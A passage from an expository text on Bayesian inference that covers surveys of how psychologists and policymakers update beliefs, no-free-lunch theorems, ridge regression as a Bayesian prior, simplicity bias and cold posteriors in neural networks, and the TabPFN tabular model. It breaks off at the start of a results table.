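A small change of mind can be Bayesian. *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* describes a researcher's admirer who stays confident in a finding after one failed replication but loses that confidence as failures accumulate. If he starts at 95 per cent and each failure is three times as probable if the original finding is false, his probability drops to 86 per cent, then 68, then 41. Strong priors can't explain the shortfall in McDiarmid's study, however, because the Bayesian answer was calculated from each participant's own prior and was therefore already closer to that prior when it was strong.

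Distrust of the replication is a better explanation. The calculation assumes that the replication measured exactly the same effect as the original study and that sampling error was the only source of error. A psychologist might reasonably think that using different participants, or a computer display instead of pencil and paper, could change the effect. If the psychologist who started at 85 per cent thinks such differences could typically shift the result by 0.1 in either direction, the replication's weight drops from 400 to 80, and her probability should fall to 61 per cent instead of 27. This is Duhem's problem again, since she can blame either the original finding or the assumption that the two studies were equivalent.

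McDiarmid tried to allow for this by looking only at cases in which people gave the replication the best possible ratings, "high quality" and "minor contextual differences". The shortfall was smaller but still substantial. People lowered their confidence only to 17 per cent when the Bayesian answer was 4, and raised it only to 83 when the Bayesian answer was 98. This is good evidence that distrust doesn't fully explain the shortfall, but it isn't conclusive. Both ratings used a three-point scale, and a person can give a study the highest rating and still doubt that it measured quite the same effect. The Bayesian answers were also close to 0 and 100, so careless answers could err much further towards the middle of the scale than away from it.

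The analysis also assumes that people's priors follow a bell curve. McDiarmid calculated that the priors would have to be about 2.75 times narrower than the fitted curves to make people's final answers correct on average, and considers this implausible. A future study could settle more of the question by asking people, before they see the result, how far a replication's true effect might differ from the original's, and including that figure in the calculation.

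For now, the study gives some support to the claim that good scientists already reason in a roughly Bayesian way, since researchers took the evidence seriously even when it went against their views. It does not show that they gave the evidence the right weight. Some of the psychologists may also have guessed the survey's purpose and overstated how much their views had changed in order to look open-minded.

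Surveys can also follow researchers who analyse data themselves. Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, designed a questionnaire for projects in which many teams independently analyse the same data. They recommend asking each team how plausible it finds the hypothesis before seeing the data and again after its analysis. Because such teams make different but defensible choices and sometimes find significant effects in opposite directions, they can change their minds in opposite directions without any of them breaking Bayes' rule. The teams answer on a four-point scale from "yes, definitely" to "no, definitely not", which is too coarse to compare with an exact Bayesian answer.

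### When the survey supplies the numbers

Distrust can affect participants' answers less if those running a survey state the prior and the likelihoods. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues did this in a 2022 survey of 1,334 researchers, reported in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023). Participants imagined giving a theory a 50 per cent probability and then seeing the results of four new experiments. If the theory was true, each experiment had a 50 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. If it was false, the chance should have been only 5 per cent, which was the significance level.

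Suppose two of the four are significant. The probability of that particular pattern is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, if the theory is true, and 0.05² × 0.95², or about 0.0023, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is nearly 28, so the theory's probability should rise to 97 per cent. The participants' average was 47 per cent, slightly below their starting average. The table compares their averages with three calculations, all in per cent.

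| Significant results | Bayesian answer | Average belief | Averaging rule | Bayesian answer with 35% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 7 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| 1 of 4 | 59 | 34 | 38 | 39 |
| 2 of 4 | 97 | 47 | 50 | 55 |
| 3 of 4 | 99.8 | 61 | 63 | 69 |
| 4 of 4 | 99.99 | 71 | 75 | 81 |

The averaging rule takes the midpoint between the prior of 50 per cent and the percentage of significant results. It comes within about four points of the average belief in every row, although it leaves out how often a false theory would produce a significant result. When van den Akker and colleagues compared each person's answers with several rules, the averaging rule clearly fitted best for 22 per cent of participants and Bayes' theorem for 2 per cent. In a similar survey of 505 researchers in 2014, the figures were 19 and 2 per cent. Nearly half the participants in each survey fitted none of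 the rules clearly, and in 2022 about a quarter gave answers that did not rise steadily with the number of significant results.

The last column of the table shows how easily one could defend the participants' answers. If they thought a false theory would produce significant results 35 per cent of the time, because researchers adjust their analyses until something works, their averages would be within ten points of the Bayesian answers. Many did have this worry, and they gave the theory lower probabilities than the others did. But the instructions gave the figure as 5 per cent, and the only reason to choose 35 is that it fits the answers, which is what Glymour complained about in historical reconstructions. Half the participants also read that the researchers had registered their analyses in advance and kept to them. This should have reduced the suspicion, but their answers were no different.

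This is the strongest evidence here against the claim that researchers' judgements approximate Bayes' theorem, though the puzzle was very artificial. In 2022, 39 per cent of the participants said they would have liked more information. A psychologist who knows the theory, the laboratories and the methods might do better than one who has only a list of significant and non-significant results.

### Too much change as well as too little

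Economists have found errors in the other direction. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 policymakers, aid-agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants imagined a programme to increase school enrolment where 90 per cent of children were already enrolled. They spread probability over its possible effects, saw the results of two hypothetical studies, and spread their probability again. Vivalt and Coville then calculated how much weight k they had given to the new evidence:

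new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

For a Bayesian with a bell-curve prior, k is the prior's variance divided by the sum of that variance and the square of the study's standard error. If her prior has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the study has a standard error of 1, k is 0.8. If the study's standard error is 4, k is 0.2.

Participants gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected, and they did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise studies. The evidence for the second bias is weaker, because it was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. In a simulation based on the typical biases, a person who reads six studies ends up expecting an effect of 4.5 percentage points instead of 4.1. The range she considers 95 per cent probable is 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2, so she is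 too certain, whereas McDiarmid's psychologists were not certain enough.

The two results are compatible if people adjust too little for the strength of evidence. Someone who always changes her mind by a moderate amount will overreact to a small study and underreact to a very large one, and many of the replications in McDiarmid's study were very large. No single correction, such as telling scientists to trust new evidence more, would then help in both cases.

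Vivalt and Coville found no significant differences in bias between researchers and policymakers, although policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations and knew less about the programmes. Individual answers were very noisy. Only 55 per cent of the values of k were between 0 and 1, and in the other cases people either moved away from the evidence or overshot it. Some of these were probably slips with the on-screen sliders. A slip produces an extreme value of k when a study's result is close to the person's first estimate.

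People's decisions were more sensitive to precision. When participants divided real money between programmes, those who saw wide confidence intervals for a programme gave it 8.4 percentage points less and gave 5.7 points more to further research. In a separate experiment, people came closer to the Bayesian answer when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. This suggests that part of the problem is how researchers present their results.

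### Matching the theorem without using it

Even if McDiarmid's psychologists had given exactly the Bayesian answers, they might not have reasoned by Bayes' theorem. Conventional meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, can also weight each estimate by 1 divided by its variance. A frequentist who treated her first impression as one more small study and averaged it with the replication using these weights would have matched the Bayesian answer exactly, without believing that hypotheses have probabilities. To learn how people reach their answers, researchers have to ask them or vary the problem so that different methods give different results. Van den Akker and colleagues did both, and the strategies people reported largely agreed with the ones their answers suggested.

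A mismatch would not refute Bayes' theorem as an ideal either. McDiarmid's statement that psychologists "should" have revised their beliefs more means only that a perfect Bayesian who trusted the replication would have done so. The study measures people against this standard, so its results cannot be evidence for or against it.

The mistakes give scientists a practical reason to calculate more and rely less on intuition. Van den Akker and colleagues recommend teaching researchers Bayes' rule, possibly together with meta-analysis. Either would have helped their participants see that two significant results in four are many more than a false theory would normally produce. The survey therefore supports explicit calculation more clearly than it supports the use of priors.

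Scientists who revise their beliefs correctly may not tell anyone. Rohrer and colleagues (2021) found in a survey across disciplines that researchers often lose confidence in their own published findings but rarely say so publicly. Other scientists then keep treating those findings as evidence, and even a reader who conditionalises perfectly on the published record will be too confident in them.

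## The assumptions inside data-driven methods

The psychologists in these surveys had to weigh the evidence themselves. An alternative is to give the data to a computer program and judge the program by its predictions, without asking anyone for a probability. The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case for this in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which divides statisticians into two cultures. He estimated that 98 per cent assume that a particular kind of random process generated the data and then estimate its unknown quantities, while the other 2 per cent treat the process as a black box and look for any rule that predicts well.

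### Breiman's case for prediction

Breiman joined the minority while working as a consultant. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in compounds without paying a chemist to study each one's mass spectrum, which records the weights of the fragments a compound breaks into. Breiman had the spectra of 30,000 compounds whose structure was known. He used 25,000 to build a decision tree, which classifies a compound using yes-or-no questions about its spectrum, and kept 5,000 to test it. The tree was right 95 per cent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

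Breiman argued that conclusions from a model are about the model, and may be false of nature if the model imitates it badly. The usual checks can miss serious faults. When he simulated data with seven variables and a curved relationship, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He preferred to judge a model by how well it predicts data not used to fit it. He suspected that the spread of Bayesian methods was a sign that statisticians' models were becoming too cumbersome to give a clear picture of nature.

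The journalist Chris Anderson went much further in *The End of Theory* (2008), writing that companies like Google, with their abundant data, "don't have to settle for models at all". If he is right, science can do without priors too.

Breiman's own example counts against this stronger claim. Before building the tree, he researched the signs that chlorine leaves in a mass spectrum and used them to design the 1,500 questions the program could choose from. His knowledge of chemistry therefore limited what the program could find. Breiman also acknowledged that the theory of such methods makes one assumption, that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution.

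### Learning without a preference

A small example shows why some such help is unavoidable. Suppose a program has to learn which of three kinds of berry are edible. Each kind is either edible or not, so there are eight possibilities. The program is told that the first two kinds are edible. Two possibilities remain: the third kind is edible in one and inedible in the other. If the program guesses "edible" with probability p, it is right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, which averages one half whatever p is. The same argument applies whatever the program is told about the first two kinds, so every method, averaged over all eight possibilities, is right about the third kind half the time.

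To do better, the program must favour one of the remaining possibilities, and the data cannot determine which because both fit perfectly. This preference is called the program's inductive bias. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) credits the computer scientist Tom Mitchell with formalising the idea in 1980.

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert proved a general version, known as a no-free-lunch theorem. If we measure error by counting wrong answers and average over every possible relation between inputs and outputs, giving each the same weight, all learning methods have the same expected error on inputs that were not in the training data.

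Wolpert's result also covers methods for choosing methods. Cross-validation divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits each candidate method to nine of them and tests it on the tenth, repeating this until every part has been used for testing. The user keeps the method that made the fewest errors. Wolpert compares this with anti-cross-validation, in which the user keeps the method that made the most errors, and finds that the two do equally well on his average.

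The uniform average is a very strong assumption. It is the weighting Carnap rejected for his three ravens, under which finding that two are black does not change the probability that the third is black. Under the same weighting, if there are 1,000 kinds of berry and the first 900 are edible, the probability that the next is edible is still one half, and the chance that the remaining 100 are all edible is less than 1 in 10^30. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz points out that anyone who adopts this average is already certain that the world is irregular.

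Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that he advocates a uniform average over problems. He uses it to prove that a method which beats another on some problems must lose to it on others. He also argues that people who defend a favourite method by saying that real problems are not uniformly distributed must also show that the true distribution suits that method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that Wolpert must justify his average before anyone else has to justify rejecting it. They keep a weaker conclusion that needs no average, which is that any fixed rule for going from data to predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. If the first two berries are safe and the third is poisonous, a rule that expects the third to resemble the first two fails, and the opposite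 rule succeeds.

### Ridge regression as a Bayesian calculation

Some preferences translate exactly into priors. Linear regression predicts a quantity by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results. The ordinary method chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors smallest. With many inputs it tends to produce large coefficients that fit accidents in the data, so statisticians often use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. It minimises

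Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σβⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the observed value for case i, ŷᵢ is the predicted value, the βⱼ are the coefficients, and λ is a number the user chooses, so nothing in the formula is a probability.

Now suppose a Bayesian thinks that the errors follow a bell curve with variance σ². Her likelihood for the data is proportional to

e^(−Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / 2σ²)

Before seeing the data, she also thinks that each coefficient, independently of the others, follows a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ². Her prior is proportional to

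e^(−Σβⱼ² / 2τ²)

Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to

e^(−[Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / 2σ² + Σβⱼ² / 2τ²])

The most probable coefficients are the ones that make the square bracket smallest. Multiplying the bracket by 2σ² does not change which ones those are, and it gives

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²) Σβⱼ²

This is the ridge formula with λ = σ²/τ². A ridge penalty of λ therefore gives the most probable coefficients for someone whose prior has variance σ²/λ. A heavy penalty corresponds to a firm opinion that the coefficients are close to zero.

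For example, suppose inputs of 1, 2 and 3 produce outputs of 2, 8 and 8, and the model has one coefficient and no intercept. Least squares estimates the coefficient by multiplying each input by its output, adding the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared inputs, which gives 42/14, or 3. Ridge regression adds λ to the denominator, so with λ = 7 the estimate is 42/21, or 2. Now suppose a Bayesian assumes an error variance of 7 and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. She averages the least-squares estimate of 3, which has a variance of 7/14, with her prior mean of 0, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. The result is (2 × 3 + 1 × 0)/3, which is also 2.

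Other penalties correspond to other priors. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends fitting curves with a polynomial of very high degree and penalising the higher powers more heavily, which amounts to a prior that is narrower for each successive power. Galileo's sixth-degree polynomial went wrong because none of its seven coefficients was penalised. With Wilson's penalty, it would use the higher powers only if they improved the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

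Even a method that translates exactly into Bayesian terms does only part of what a Bayesian does. Ridge regression gives a single answer, whereas a Bayesian has a probability distribution over all the possible answers. The lasso, a popular alternative, penalises the sizes of the coefficients instead of their squares, which corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at zero. The lasso often sets coefficients to exactly zero, but a Bayesian with that prior spreads her probability over a continuous range, so she gives probability 0 to any coefficient being exactly zero, both before and after seeing the data.

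### Looser translations

Many other choices affect how a program generalises, and some are much harder to express as priors. A neural network, for example, is a program with many adjustable weights, which training changes until the outputs match the examples. One choice is the network's architecture, which is the arrangement of its connections. Networks for recognising images often apply the same small pattern-detector to every part of a picture. A Bayesian can describe this as giving probability 0 to any rule that recognises cats only on the left.

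A neural network with randomly chosen starting weights computes some function, so its architecture and the method of choosing those weights define a probability distribution over functions before training begins. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) explains that mathematicians have worked out this distribution for very wide networks. But training is not conditionalisation. The same paper reports that a network trained in small steps can fit its data perfectly and still retain much of its random starting point. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) suggests that researchers could compare architectures as Jefferys and Berger compared theories of gravity, by their average likelihoods, "if only we knew how to compute" them.

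Users also stop training early to keep a program from fitting chance patterns in the data. This resembles a ridge penalty, since coefficients that start at zero have less time to grow, but the match is imperfect. At each step of a simple training procedure, a coefficient covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its best-fitting value, and the fraction is larger for inputs that vary more. Suppose one coefficient covers half the remaining distance at each step, and another, whose input is unrelated to the first, covers a twentieth. After two steps they have covered 75 per cent and about 10 per cent. A ridge penalty that stopped the first at 75 per cent would let the second reach 23 per cent. A bell-curve prior could reproduce both figures only if its width for each coefficient depended on how much that coefficient's input varied in this data set, and it would be odd for a prior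 opinion about the coefficients to depend on that.

People also decide which data to use. If engineers add a mirror image of every photograph, they teach the program that the direction a cat faces doesn't affect whether it is a cat, an assumption that a prior could express. If they throw out blurred photographs, they change the evidence the program receives, and a Bayesian would have to represent that change in the likelihood. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that bias can enter even earlier, when someone decides what counts as an input and what counts as an answer.

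### Rules that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think people have drawn the wrong lesson from the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems concern rules that take only data and return predictions. Many standard methods also need a model, which the user supplies for each problem. Conditionalisation is one of them, since it requires a prior. Another is empirical risk minimisation, in which the user specifies a set of candidate rules and the program picks the one with the fewest errors on the training data.

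A method of this kind has no bias that needs justifying until someone supplies a model. The critic's complaint is then about whether the model suits the particular problem, and Breiman could have answered it with facts about chlorine. This is close to Norton's view that facts about each subject justify the inductions in it, although Norton, unlike Sterkenburg and Grünwald, rejects general rules of induction.

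The method itself can have a mathematical guarantee. Suppose there are N candidate rules and n training examples, drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. On average, the error rate of the rule that the program picks exceeds that of the best candidate by no more than

√(ln N / 2n)

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is 1.9 percentage points, and with a million candidates it is only 2.6. The guarantee holds whatever the true relation between inputs and outputs, and it doesn't require anyone to assign probabilities to the candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a similar bound for a simple form of cross-validation, in which the user fits several methods to half the data and tests them on the other half. With 100 methods and 10,000 examples, the chosen method's average error rate is within 2.1 points of the best one's.

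If the user reverses either procedure and picks the candidate with the most errors, the same mathematics shows that the result will be close to the worst available. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it absurd to call a procedure and its reverse equally justified.

These guarantees are compatible with Wolpert's theorem because they only ensure results close to the best candidate's. If every relation between inputs and outputs were equally probable, and there were vastly more possible inputs than examples, all million candidates would almost certainly be wrong about half the time, so coming within 2.6 points of the best would be worthless. The user cannot avoid choosing candidates by including every possible rule. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about a million possible cases and 2 to the power of a million possible rules. For 10,000 examples, the formula then gives a limit on excess error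 of about 600 percentage points.

Wolpert also objects that the guarantees describe how a method performs over many possible samples when the true relation is fixed. A scientist has one known sample and an unknown relation, and without a prior cannot use the guarantees to infer how probable any relation is given that sample. Howson makes the same argument against Mayo when he says that a test's error rate does not give the probability that a patient has the disease. The argument is mathematically correct, but a frequentist can reply that a method with a low error rate in every possible situation is worth using even if no one can say how probable it is that a particular answer is wrong.

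Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that their account does not justify the models. Defending a model requires earlier inductions, which leads to the same regress that Norton's theory faces. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly concludes that no model has an absolute justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also say that neural networks fit their account badly, because it is hard to separate a network's model from the method that trains it.

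### The simplicity bias of neural networks

Large neural networks can represent almost any function. Researchers showed in 2016 that networks for classifying photographs could memorise photographs with random labels, yet the same networks did well on new photographs when trained on correct labels. A limit on what they can represent therefore cannot explain their success. They must tend towards some of the functions that fit the data more than others.

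Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this tendency on a problem small enough to analyse. Their networks gave a yes-or-no answer to each of the 128 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs, so there were 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers chose a target function, trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a program that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test cases, as we would expect from the berry example.

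Mingard and colleagues set the networks' weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed before training. They measured a function's complexity by how far a computer could compress the list of its 128 outputs. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. They then weakened this bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The altered networks made many more errors than the originals when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

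Even the weaker preference gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. But each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so complex functions together still had most of the probability. In the more successful networks, a function's probability fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose.

Mingard and colleagues then treated the frequencies from the random networks as a prior. A function either fits all the training cases or does not, so its likelihood is 1 or 0. With some approximations, they calculated a posterior for the complexity of the learned function, and it matched the main pattern in networks trained in the usual way. They could not do the whole calculation for photographs because they could not compute the likelihoods, but weakening the preference for simplicity hurt performance there too. They also warn that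 the training procedure probably adds other useful preferences, which may explain much of the success of the largest systems.

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of learning, and relies on a guarantee that uses a prior in an unusual way. Before seeing the data, someone assigns every possible function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. For n independent examples, it is then at least 95 per cent probable that every function satisfies

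true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln 20) / 2n]

The weights can be based on file size, halving with each extra bit, as in Solomonoff's prior. If a trained network can be compressed to 1,000 bits and there were 50,000 examples, its true error rate is at most 8.3 points above its training error rate. At 100,000 bits the margin is 83 points, which is too large to be useful. Wilson cites a calculation of this type showing that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6 per cent of images from a standard collection.

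The guarantee doesn't explain why a preference for short files should work in practice. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data also happen to have high weights. What counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the functions, and the paper regards the networks' "Occam's razor" as a substantive assumption that the name makes sound respectable. Wilson also suggests that larger networks do well partly because weight settings that generalise well take up more of the available space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) objects that whether a setting generalises well depends on what the network has to predict, so the amount of space cannot be the basic explanation.

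### Biases that nobody believes

Some Bayesians conclude that data-driven methods are Bayesian in disguise. In one sense they are, since we can construct a matching prior for any program that gives a probability for each new observation. Suppose a program gives rain a probability of 0.5 on the first day, 0.6 after one wet day and 0.7 after two. Multiplying these gives two wet days a probability of 0.30 and three a probability of 0.21. Someone who starts with those figures as her prior and conditionalises on two wet days gets 0.21/0.30, or 0.7, the same as the program. The same construction works even for a program that becomes more confident of sunshine the longer it rains. Glymour's complaint about historical reconstructions therefore applies here too, since we learn nothing from an agreement that we could always have arranged.

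Mingard and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured their prior separately and used it to predict what training would produce, and the prediction could have failed. But their prior is the frequency with which random weights produce each function. They changed it by widening a range of numbers, while their opinion of the target, which they had chosen themselves, stayed the same.

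Ridge regression supports the same conclusion. Users often choose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error. The variance of the matching prior, σ²/λ, then depends on the data, so it cannot describe what the user believed beforehand. A Bayesian could spread her probability over several variances and update on the data, but that would be a different calculation. Even in explicitly Bayesian machine learning, according to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, most practitioners choose priors partly for convenience or to limit the worst case. Wilson's guarantee goes furthest, because its weights need not be true or match the preferences of the program that learned the function. The bound still holds if the weights are badly chosen, though it becomes looser.

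Every successful method needs a bias. Users don't have to believe that bias to apply the method, but they do have to believe that errors on held-out data are a good guide to future errors. Wolpert regards this belief as an implicit prior over possible worlds, one that is "quite difficult to express mathematically" and that scientists never debate.

Random sampling gives a more direct reason for it. Suppose a program makes 100 errors on 1,000 held-out cases, drawn at random from the population on which people will use it. A standard bound puts its true error rate within 4.3 percentage points of 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the true relation is. If the program were wrong half the time, it would do this well less than once in 10^150 tests. Someone who accepted Wolpert's uniform average would have to attribute the result to luck and still expect errors in half of all new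 cases. Rejecting that view because it makes the result so improbable is, strictly speaking, the inference that Howson called fallacious, but only priors that nobody holds would overturn the conclusion here.

This is a strong defence of Breiman's criterion as long as new cases come from the same population as the test cases. But patients at one hospital may differ from those at the hospital where a program was tested, and physicists often want to know what will happen in conditions nobody has sampled. Low error also does not identify the right explanation. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and Breiman found that many of the resulting equations typically predict about equally well. He gives three examples, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), Judea Pearl, a computer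 scientist who studies causation, recalls being unhappy with how much Breiman emphasised prediction.

Bayesians have their own measure of predictive success, the average likelihood. It equals the probability of the first observation, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, so a model scores well if it forecasts each observation well from the earlier ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald credit the statistician Philip Dawid with first pointing out its close relation to cross-validation. The main difference is how much data each forecast can use. In the earlier example of 100 measurements with an average of 0.25, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 lowered the Bayes factor about tenfold. If the first measurement was close to that average, forecasting that measurement alone accounts for a factor of seven. Cross-validation in ten parts tests only forecasts based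 on 90 measurements, and with that much data the two priors give almost identical forecasts.

For a program that will always have plenty of data, the early forecasts are irrelevant, and cross-validation tests what the program's users care about. Cross-validation is less suitable for comparing theories. With a long series of observations of Mercury, a Newtonian could fit the adjustable quantity to nine tenths of them and predict the rest about as well as Einstein, so cross-validation would hardly distinguish the two theories. The average likelihood is higher for Einstein's theory because it predicts the size of Mercury's anomaly without needing any observations of it.

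## Experiments comparing Bayesian and data-driven methods

Cross-validation can test whether a Bayesian method predicts better than its rivals on the same data, though it can hardly be used to choose between Einstein's theory and Newton's. Researchers have run such comparisons on neural networks and tables of records. They have also tested programs that search for physical laws, and language models that revise probabilities as evidence comes in.

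### Sharpened posteriors in neural networks

Ordinary training gives a neural network one setting of its weights. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over all possible settings and updates it on the data to get a posterior. It then predicts by averaging over many settings, and those with higher posterior probability have more influence. Researchers can't calculate the posterior exactly for a large network, so they approximate it, often by sampling settings.

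Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, did this for two networks, one that sorted small photographs into ten categories and one that judged whether film reviews were favourable. The averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Wenzel and colleagues then raised the posterior to a power:

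sharpened posterior ∝ [likelihood × prior]^(1/T)

The number T is called the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives Bayes' theorem, and a lower one concentrates the probability on the best settings. For example, someone with a flat prior who sees 6 patients in 10 recover has a posterior of Beta(7,5). At a temperature of 1/10 it becomes Beta(61,41), as if 60 patients in 100 had recovered. A low-temperature, or "cold", posterior therefore counts the same evidence several times, which a Bayesian should not do. Yet the photograph network predicted much better at temperatures below 1/10, and even at 1/10,000 it beat both the Bayesian posterior and ordinary training.

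The problem could have come from the sampling, the prior or the likelihood. When Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from the model's own prior, the best temperature was 1. The theorem therefore worked as it should when its assumptions were true, and the problem came from something about the real data or the approximation.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to rule out bad sampling. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the posterior by simulating a particle that slides across it, and ran it on 512 specialised processors. For one set of photographs, this took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the training data. At a temperature of 1, the Bayesian average now beat an ordinary network on photographs and film reviews. It also beat the averaged predictions of 50 networks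 that started from different random weights, a method called a deep ensemble.

An ensemble can be built without computing a posterior, yet its predictions were closer to those of the carefully sampled posterior than the predictions of mean-field variational inference were. Mean-field variational inference is a standard Bayesian approximation that gives each weight its own bell curve and ignores dependencies between weights. So an experiment that compares a "Bayesian" network with a plain ensemble may be comparing a poor approximation to the posterior with a better one.

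Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posteriors mostly to data augmentation, or training on altered copies of each photograph. When they turned it off in Wenzel and colleagues' own program, the effect disappeared. The usual likelihood doesn't properly count the information these copies add, so sharpening the posterior may partly correct the mistake. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, cite later work in which the effect survived a more careful Bayesian treatment of the copies.

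Another possible cause is the way people collect and clean the photographs. Suppose they keep a picture only if three people independently give it the same label. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, the probability that all three say "cat" is 0.8³, or about 0.51. The standard likelihood uses 0.8, as if one person had labelled a randomly chosen picture. Using the cube would sharpen the likelihood in much the same way as a temperature of 1/3, but the sharpening would follow from Bayes' theorem.

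Cheng and colleagues tested the remaining possible explanations without any augmentation. They combined four families of prior with several approximations to the posterior, on three image datasets and at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The choice of prior family made little difference, but the approximation mattered much more, and mean-field methods benefited strongly from cooling. Cheng and colleagues cite another 2026 result that these methods can make predictions too uncertain, which cooling compensates for. Their experiments did not vary each prior's settings, so the result doesn't rule out priors in general as a cause. An earlier study had found that priors better suited to a network's architecture could change the effect.

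The effect also appears outside image and text classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), Bayesian programs that learned to play simple video games scored higher at lower temperatures. As of 2026, cold posteriors seem to have several causes other than Bayes' theorem itself. For people without the computing power to make 60 million passes through their data, Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the approximation and tuning the temperature on held-out data before putting much effort into simple priors. That is sensible, but anyone who does it is using prediction error, the data-driven method's criterion, to decide how much the evidence should count.

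### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Izmailov and colleagues tested Bayesian neural networks on photographs corrupted in 16 ways, such as by adding noise. The computationally intensive Bayesian average was the worst of the five methods they compared, and a single ordinary network did better when the corruption was severe. Supporters of Bayesian networks had expected them to do especially well when new cases differ from the training data, because an average over many settings of the network should be less confident about unfamiliar cases.

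Izmailov and other colleagues explained much of this in a second paper the same year. Suppose a corner pixel is black, or 0, in every training photograph. Its weight is always multiplied by 0, so the photographs contain no evidence about the weight, and conditionalisation leaves its prior unchanged. If noise later brightens the pixel, each sampled setting of the weights adds a different random number to the prediction. Ordinary training with a ridge penalty would have shrunk the weight to zero. The Bayesian network's uncertainty about the weight was correct given its prior, but its designers had chosen that prior for convenience and had no reason to think the weight might be large.

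Representing uncertainty explicitly helped a little. The Bayesian average was somewhat better than the ensemble at detecting images that belonged to none of the categories it had learned. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.857 on one set of unfamiliar images and 0.881 on another, while the ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A method designed for this task scored 0.991 on the second set.

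### TabPFN and tables of data

Much of the data in medicine and business comes in tables, with a row for each patient or customer. The usual way to make predictions from them has been gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents a very different method, TabPFN, a neural network that was trained to imitate Bayesian prediction before receiving any of the user's data.

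For example, suppose a computer simulates a million coins, with biases spread evenly from 0 to 1, and tosses each one three times. A network receives the first two results and estimates the probability of heads on the third. About 333,000 coins land heads on the first two tosses, and about 250,000 of those land heads again. If training uses a strictly proper scoring rule, the network's best answer after two heads is 250,000/333,000, or about 3/4. Laplace's rule gives the same answer, with the even spread of simulated biases as the prior. The network can learn this rule without being given Bayes' theorem.

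TabPFN's designers trained it on invented tables instead of coins. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), a program generated about 130 million of these tables from random systems of causes and effects. The network saw some rows of each table in full and predicted an outcome for the others. Given a real table, it makes its predictions in one pass, with no further training. Each prediction approximates an average over every system the program could have produced, with each system weighted by its posterior probability.

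*Position* (2025) reports that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 5 seconds than any of its rivals did after four hours of tuning. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also found that TabPFN outscored XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, averaging 0.854 to 0.828 on 49 datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the TabPFN-3 version beat another boosted-tree program on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting which borrowers would default, and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders would lose.

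Results on medical data were more mixed. The table shows four of the comparisons in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026). MIMIC and eICU are large databases of intensive-care patients.

| Data | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
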